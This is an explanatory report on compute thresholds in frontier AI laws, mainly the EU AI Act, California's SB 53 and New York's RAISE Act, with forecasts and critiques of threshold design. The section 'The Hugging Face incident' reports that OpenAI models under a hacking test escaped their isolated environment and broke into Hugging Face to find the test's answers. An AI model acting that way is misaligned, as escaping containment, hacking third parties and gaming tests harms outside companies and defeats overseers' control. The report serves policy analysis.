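The Act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", according to the copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The EU's definition covers only floating-point operations, so in theory a developer that trained partly with integers could have a smaller total under the EU's rules than under California's. California's total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Unlike the EU's rules, the Act doesn't mention synthetic data.

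Duties depend on the developer's size as well:

| Duty | Any frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a basic report on each new frontier model | Yes | Yes, with summaries of its risk assessments |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk | No | Yes |
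| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | No | Yes |
| Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers also have to publish reports and disclose incidents, but the Act's penalty section refers only to large ones.

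In California, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a frontier model and has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to exceed the threshold. A company that adds 10^24 FLOP to another company's model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP therefore doesn't appear to qualify. California has no equivalent of the one-third rule.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify that it does.

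### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on frontier models, which focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) traces both states' laws to California's example.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also sets a threshold of 10^26 operations. The bill the legislature first passed applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on training compute. The version agreed with the governor replaced this with California's test of $500 million in annual revenue. Large developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

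The spending test for company size would have covered some companies that the revenue test can miss. For example, a young company with rich investors and few customers could spend $300 million on training in a year and have revenue of only $50 million.

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It places extra safety duties on operators of "high-performance" AI systems, those above a certain amount of compute (Cooley, *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, 2026). Similar legal obligations had applied in the EU since August 2025, though without fines. Officials nevertheless considered South Korea's the first of their kind in the world, according to Jie's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (2026).

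The Act leaves the compute threshold to a presidential decree, and a draft of the decree set it at 10^26 FLOP. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reports that the science ministry said in December 2025 it would finalise the decree largely as drafted. But *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* (Digital Policy Alert, 2026) describes the signed text as omitting the drafted provisions on safety and providers' obligations. If that is right, the duty exists but may have no compute threshold. This would make little difference for now, since the ministry also promised flexible enforcement and a temporary suspension of fines.

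### One model under both laws

Meta reports that training Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is nearly four times the EU's threshold and 38% of California's. Meta released the model in July 2024, so it has until August 2027 to meet its EU duties for the model.

Suppose instead that Meta planned the same run in 2027, on the same 16,384 chips. It would take 78 days at the original average pace. In 2028, Meta would add 7 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning to the model, for a total of 1.08 × 10^26 FLOP. The dates are invented, and the example assumes that Meta has no other frontier model.

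| Date | Event | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | Meta settles on the plan | Two weeks to notify begin | Nothing |
| 15 March | | Deadline for notifying the Commission | Nothing |
| 1 April | Pretraining starts | The model's regulated life begins | Nothing |
| 21 April | Total passes 10^25 FLOP | Systemic-risk duties apply | Nothing |
| 18 June | Pretraining ends | Risk assessment continues | Nothing |
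| 1 September | Release | Documentation, copyright policy and content summary due | Nothing |
| 1 February 2028 | Reinforcement learning starts | Same model, so Meta updates its assessments | Meta becomes a large frontier developer and needs a published framework |
| 1 June | Release of the new version | Updated documentation due | Report with risk summaries due |

The EU's notification deadline falls five weeks before the model reaches the threshold. In California, Meta's status changes when the extra training starts, although the total passes 10^26 FLOP only when that training is almost 90% complete. Both laws therefore depend on a forecast, and a developer that misjudges how much reinforcement learning it will do could miss when its duties begin.

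The row for 21 April follows the Commission's reading of the Act. The Commission considers a model's life to begin at the start of the large pretraining run and expects providers to manage systemic risks throughout that life. A provider might dispute this reading because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

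### How regulators learn the number

No regulator measures training compute directly. The EU learns the figure from the provider's notification, and Executive Order 14110 also relied on companies' reports. California has no routine way to learn it, because the reports that SB 53 requires cover matters such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses, but not its compute.

The EU requires the most records. According to the annex reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, a provider's technical documentation must include the computational resources used in training (such as the number of operations), the training time, and the known or estimated energy consumption. The Commission can request this documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance (RGPD's *Article 91*). A provider that gives a false or misleading answer risks a fine.

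Reported energy use provides a rough check on the declared total. Meta's 30.8 million H100-hours for Llama 3.1 405B, at the chip's rated 700 watts, come to about 21.6 gigawatt-hours. If a provider reported that much energy but only 9 × 10^24 FLOP, its H100s would have run at about 8% of their BF16 peak. Some runs may be that inefficient, but the Commission would have reason to ask for the chip-hours.

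The Commission can also examine the model itself, and may appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code (European Commission, *Article 92*). This evaluation can show what the model can do, which is arguably what the law is meant to address. It can't recover the number of operations from the finished parameters, because the same parameters could have come from a short run or from one with far more discarded synthetic data.

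These checks work best once the Commission suspects something. A provider that estimates its own total at 9 × 10^24 FLOP sends no notification, and if the model has a qualifying open licence, the provider doesn't have to keep the technical documentation either. Outside estimates could prompt an inquiry, since the Commission may designate a model that it learns about without a notification. But even an estimate that Epoch AI labels "confident" can be wrong by a factor of three, which is too imprecise to settle a case near the threshold. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's research centre, treats verifying declared and undeclared training runs as an unsolved problem.

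The remaining check on reported compute is people inside the companies. The AI Office has opened a secure channel for staff to report violations. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but its new protections cover employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which may not include an engineer who runs the training cluster and so knows the chip-hours. SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk and about a developer's compliance with its own framework, but it has no specific rule against understating compute.

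### Thresholds and their status in December 2026

The amounts below are in FLOP, except that the US rules also count integer operations.

| Instrument | Line | What counts | Who is covered | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Above 10^25 | Cumulative training compute | Providers on the EU market | Notify, test, reduce risks, report incidents | In force, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
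| EU guidelines, general-purpose models | Above 10^23, with text, speech, image or video output | Compute that updates the parameters | Providers on the EU market | Documentation, copyright policy, content summary | In use, but not binding |
| EU guidelines, modified models | Above a third of the original's compute | Compute for the modification | Companies that modify another's model | A provider's duties, mostly limited to the modification | In use, but not binding |
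| California, SB 53 | Above 10^26 | Original run and later modifications | Frontier developers, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Model reports, incident reports, safety framework | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Above 10^26 | Training compute | Large developers, above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, incident reports | Enacted, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
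| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26 in the draft decree | Cumulative training compute | Operators of high-performance AI | Risk assessment and management | Act in force since 22 January 2026; accounts of the decree conflict |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Above 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data | Training compute | Developers | Reports to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US AI Diffusion Framework | Above 10^26 | Training compute | Exporters of closed models' parameters | Export licence | Withdrawn in May 2025 |

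## Whether compute thresholds catch the right models

The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP covers Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from 2024. By Anthropic's account, California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP misses most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, although some of them advanced the frontier. So a threshold can cover models that pose little risk and miss riskier ones. How serious these errors are depends on the threshold's purpose.

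### Compute as a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends compute thresholds in detail. A developer can calculate training compute cheaply and estimate it before training starts. A company that rents out chips can check the figure without learning the developer's secrets. Models trained with more compute also tend to be more capable, which makes them more useful to criminals and makes their failures more harmful, because more people rely on them. Since compute is expensive, a threshold mostly spares small developers.

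Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk, so they want to use the threshold only as a first filter. A developer whose model exceeds it would have to notify the regulator and test the model, and the results would determine which safeguards the model needs. A regulator could require some precautions from the start, as long as the developer could drop them if they proved unnecessary.

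The case for outside checks is weaker than the case for early estimates. A cloud company knows how many chip-hours it sold, but it needs to know the chips' utilisation to calculate total compute, and it may not be able to tell a final training run from an experiment. Researchers without such records can check a model's compute even less reliably.

Heim and Koessler's recommendation to count only pretraining compute is harder to defend now that developers have greatly expanded reinforcement learning. They recommended it because scaling laws describe pretraining, later stages usually added about 1% to the compute, and companies may fine-tune the same model many times. They knew that post-training could improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. GPT-4o and o3 probably started from similar pretrained models, so a pretraining-only rule would treat them much alike, even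 though o3 is far more capable.

### Hooker's objection

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, concluded in 2024 that fixed compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her description of the link between compute and risk as "highly uncertain and rapidly changing".

 

Ansari (2026) also argues in *Beyond Training* that risk doesn't rise steadily with compute, because much depends on how people use a model after training.

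Hooker is right that the link between compute and capability changes quickly. If efficiency triples each year, a capability that first took 10^26 FLOP takes only 10^25 about two years later. If efficiency rises sixfold each year, the same drop takes about 15 months. But compute still separates models well when they differ greatly in how much they used. A threshold should therefore classify most models correctly but misclassify many of those close to it.

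Heim and Koessler answer that Hooker misjudges what thresholds are for. They argue that a first filter can be rough if better tests follow it, and that regulators can move it as methods improve. This is a good reply to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, since later tests can clear them. The reply is weaker for models that fall below the threshold, because they may never get those tests. The EU has a partial remedy, as the Commission can designate such a model if it learns about it.

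It is also unclear whether regulators should raise or lower the threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Heim and Koessler also give reasons to raise it: models above the threshold may turn out to be safer than expected, cheaper compute may push more companies over it that can't easily bear the cost of complying, and society may get better at coping with attacks and failures.

### How many models a fixed threshold will cover

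In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had taken more than 10^25 FLOP to train and two had taken more than 10^26, according to estimates cited by Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They forecast these totals for the end of 2028:

| Threshold | Median forecast | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 165 models | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 81 models | 45 to 148 |

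The forecast starts with all the compute used for AI, including running finished models. Kumar and Manning had two estimates of its growth, 3.4 times a year from a study of chip supply and use, and 6.3 times a year from past training runs. They gave the lower one three times as much weight:

(3 × 3.4 + 6.3) / 4 ≈ 4.1 times a year

They then assumed that 40% of this compute would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after that. In the remaining steps, they divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In their data on 296 models from 2017 to 2023, the largest run of a year typically used between a tenth and a half of that year's total. Each size band contained models ten times larger than those in the band below, and its models together used roughly ten times as much compute.

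Their figures for 2023 show how this method produces a model count. Training compute that year totaled 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP, and the largest model, Google's Gemini Ultra, took 5 × 10^25. About 90% of the total, or 1.22 × 10^26, went to models within a factor of ten of Gemini Ultra. A typical model in that band, halfway along a logarithmic scale, would take 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so the band would contain about eight models. As total compute grows, the bands move up past the fixed threshold, and more new models exceed it each year.

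The number of models subject to legal duties could be higher than forecast. The data came from Epoch AI's database, which leaves out many models that aren't notable, and the forecast doesn't count companies that modify someone else's model. The number could also be lower, because the forecast includes models that nobody offers in the EU. The forecast for 10^26 FLOP now looks more doubtful than the one for 10^25, because it assumes that leading developers keep moving to larger training runs, while most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below 10^26.

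An up-to-date count of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP would involve a lot of guesswork. Epoch AI's 2025 list had 33 models that probably exceeded that level, but Costa later found no compute figure for any of the closed 2026 models in his sample.

A high count doesn't prove that the threshold is too low. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-6 Astra is 94 times the EU's threshold. If the largest runs grow fivefold each year, they will reach about 3,500 times the threshold by the end of 2028. A model just above the threshold will then be tiny by comparison, but if efficiency improves three- to sixfold a year, it will be as capable as one trained in September 2026 with 1.2 to 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

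Whether the law should still cover a model once better ones exist depends on the kind of danger. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is still dangerous after better models appear. For hacking, it might matter more that defenders have something better.

### A threshold tied to the largest run

Kumar and Manning also tested a threshold that moves with the frontier. It covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far:

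threshold = compute of the largest run / 10

The median forecast is that 14 to 16 new models a year would meet this test from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35. Because the threshold rises with the models' training compute, the number stays fairly steady, which would suit a regulator with a fixed staff.

The table applies three thresholds to models whose training compute is known or estimated. The relative threshold is 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP, based on GPT-6 Astra as the largest run.

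| Model | Training compute, in FLOP | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Within ten times of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 9.4 × 10^26, outside estimate | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | 2.1 × 10^26, outside estimate | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | Below 10^26, company statement | Unclear | No | Probably not |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10^25, reported | Yes | No | No |
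| Qwen3-235B (2025) | 4.8 × 10^24, from reported inputs | No | No | No |

The relative threshold excludes Llama 3.1 405B, which seems sensible for an old model that used a lot of compute for its level of performance. But it still includes GPT-4.5, which o3 surpassed, and probably excludes most of the newer Claude models. Tying the threshold to the largest training run limits how many models it covers, but doesn't make compute a better guide to capability.

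It also makes the law depend on a figure that outsiders have to estimate. If the estimate for GPT-6 Astra is wrong by a factor of three, the threshold could be anywhere from 3.1 × 10^25 to 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP. A developer planning a run couldn't be sure whether it would exceed the threshold, because a competitor might finish a larger run first. A regulator could reduce this uncertainty by setting the threshold once a year, but it would still need the leading companies to report their totals.

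### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well some of its models could hack, with their usual safety restrictions reduced or switched off. The models escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. They carried out 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to the California Assembly's background paper for legislators, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026).

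California's SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the break-in. In December, Anthropic's McCandlish blamed the compute threshold, citing a state review as finding that the 10^26 line alone put such incidents outside the law's scope. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* instead points to the law's reporting rules, which cover only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and expressly exclude the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

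If KQED is right, a lower compute threshold wouldn't have made the incident reportable. Both explanations could still be true, because the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI called more capable, and either could have taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train. But the incident is weak evidence about where to set the threshold. McCandlish's disclosure that some models advanced the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP is much stronger evidence.

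California published the review, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. The recommendations in the official summary, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), don't mention the compute threshold. They call for baseline state standards for all AI companies, independent testing from training through deployment, and wider reporting of safety incidents. They would also let the state order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. Wider reporting would address the gap that KQED describes, wherever the compute threshold is set.

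When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), from an expert group that advised the state, found fixed thresholds both too narrow and too broad, according to a summary by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*. A small model that helps design malware might need scrutiny, while a large one that a company uses only to analyse business data might not.

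SB 53 nevertheless relies on a fixed threshold. A California Assembly committee analysis records that legislators, to meet opponents' concerns, excluded models below the threshold and removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition by regulation. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told KQED that he still considered the law strong. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that after the hack he called the law's failure to cover it a mistake.

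### Compute spent after training

A developer can also make a model more capable by giving it more compute when it answers, such as by letting it reason longer or make many attempts. Ansari reviewed the EU's threshold, the revoked US executive order and Britain's emerging rules, and found that none of them imposes duties based on this compute. He suggests, using illustrative numbers, that a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that makes many attempts. Replacing training compute this way should work best for tasks such as coding, where a computer can check which attempt succeeded.

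Adding this compute to the training total wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters makes 1,000 attempts at a hard task and writes 100,000 tokens each time. At two operations per parameter for each token, that takes 2 × 10^19 FLOP, or about a quarter of a petaflop/s-day. This could turn failure into success, but it is only 1/500,000 of the EU's threshold. A rule that accounted for this effect would have to be based on how people use the model, or on tests that give the model a generous compute budget.

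A law also cannot easily attribute the extra compute to the developer. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run as many attempts as they can afford, long after the developer has completed its risk assessment. Ansari concludes that training thresholds are still useful for picking out models to examine, but that regulators also need ways to monitor deployed models, for example through the cloud companies that run them.

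### The dispute over 10^25 in the United States

Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for US law since June 2026. David Sacks, a former Trump administration adviser, objected on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had appealed for federal legislation. Sacks argued that a threshold this low would impose costs that large companies could absorb more easily than smaller firms and independent developers. He also pointed out that leading models take about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times more, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

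His figure for the frontier agrees with the outside estimate for GPT-6 Astra, but most of Anthropic's models took less than a tenth as much compute. A threshold near 10^27 and California's present threshold would both have missed all of those models. Anthropic's disclosure gave no lower limit on their compute, so it doesn't show whether a threshold of 10^25 is low enough to catch them.

Sacks's point about cost is easier to test. At 40% of an H100's BF16 peak and $2 per chip-hour, 10^25 FLOP takes 7 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million. Few independent developers could pay that for a single run, but a well-funded start-up could. If chip performance per dollar keeps improving by a factor of 1.49 a year, the same run will cost about $3 million in four years, and smaller companies will be able to reach the threshold. A company that can afford the run may still lack the staff to do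 risk assessments and deal with regulators.

A separate test of the developer's size would meet much of this objection. Two California bills introduced on 7 December 2026 use the 10^25 threshold. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that AB 1 would lower SB 53's threshold to that level, add evaluators who work inside the companies and strengthen enforcement. SB 27 goes further and would limit how fast the biggest developers advance, by capping the share of compute they spend on frontier research and development and making them wait before using a new model for that work.

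SB 27's cap would apply only to a developer that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past 12 months and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. An independent developer with one $14 million run would be far below the spending threshold. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, but they worry that a company could avoid both the cap and the waiting period by doing its research with models below the compute threshold.

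Lifland and colleagues think a new model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can probably already beat a larger one that is several months old. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, such a model would match a six-month-old one trained with up to 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. At the highest published estimate, 60-fold a year, that limit rises to 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Their concern is therefore justified if progress is very fast or if the older model used fairly little compute, as some of Anthropic's apparently did. They recommend removing or revising the exemption.

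### Capability tests and developer spending

Capability tests measure danger more directly than compute does. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. But a government can't test every model, so it still needs a way to choose which ones to test, and compute is one of the few figures available early. A test can also miss an ability that the testers fail to bring out.

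Testing before release is too late for some risks, because a model can cause harm during the test. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a capability test, and at least one of them hadn't been released. Regulators would need rules for how developers contain a model during testing that apply before anyone knows the results.

Spending tests apply to the developer instead of the model. Most of a company's research compute may go into work other than its final training runs. A company that spends billions on research would stay covered even if its best model were small, and it would usually know before training began that it was covered. Spending tests can miss a small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply, perhaps by training on the outputs of a larger model.

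| Test | What it catches | When the answer is known | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute threshold | Large training runs | Before training, from an estimate | Efficient smaller models |
| Relative compute threshold | Runs close to the largest | Once the largest run's total is known | Efficient smaller models |
| Capability test | Models that show a dangerous ability | During or after training | Abilities that the testers don't find |
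| Developer's spending | Every model from a big developer | From the company's accounts, often before training | Capable models from small developers |
| Number of users | Widely used models | After release | Dangerous models with few users |

A law that applies only when a developer meets both a compute test and a spending test covers fewer harmless models, but it also misses dangerous models that fail either one. SB 27 works this way, as do SB 53's duties for large developers. SB 1047 also applied a cost test to modified models, covering them only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million (the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*).

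A proposed California initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists several signs of a company's scale, including a valuation above $10 billion, research spending above $500 million a year and training runs above 10^26 FLOP. To be covered, a company must also control AI systems that meet a capability requirement. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) describes a similar measure in which a new state commission would set the capability threshold. A capability test would exempt large companies with harmless products, but a developer might not know whether the law applied until it had built the system.

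In the EU, compute alone doesn't decide which models fall under the strictest rules. The Commission can add a model below the threshold because of its capabilities, and a provider can argue that its model above the threshold should be exempt. This makes a low threshold easier to defend than in California, where SB 53 has no way to exempt a harmless model above the threshold or add a dangerous one below it.
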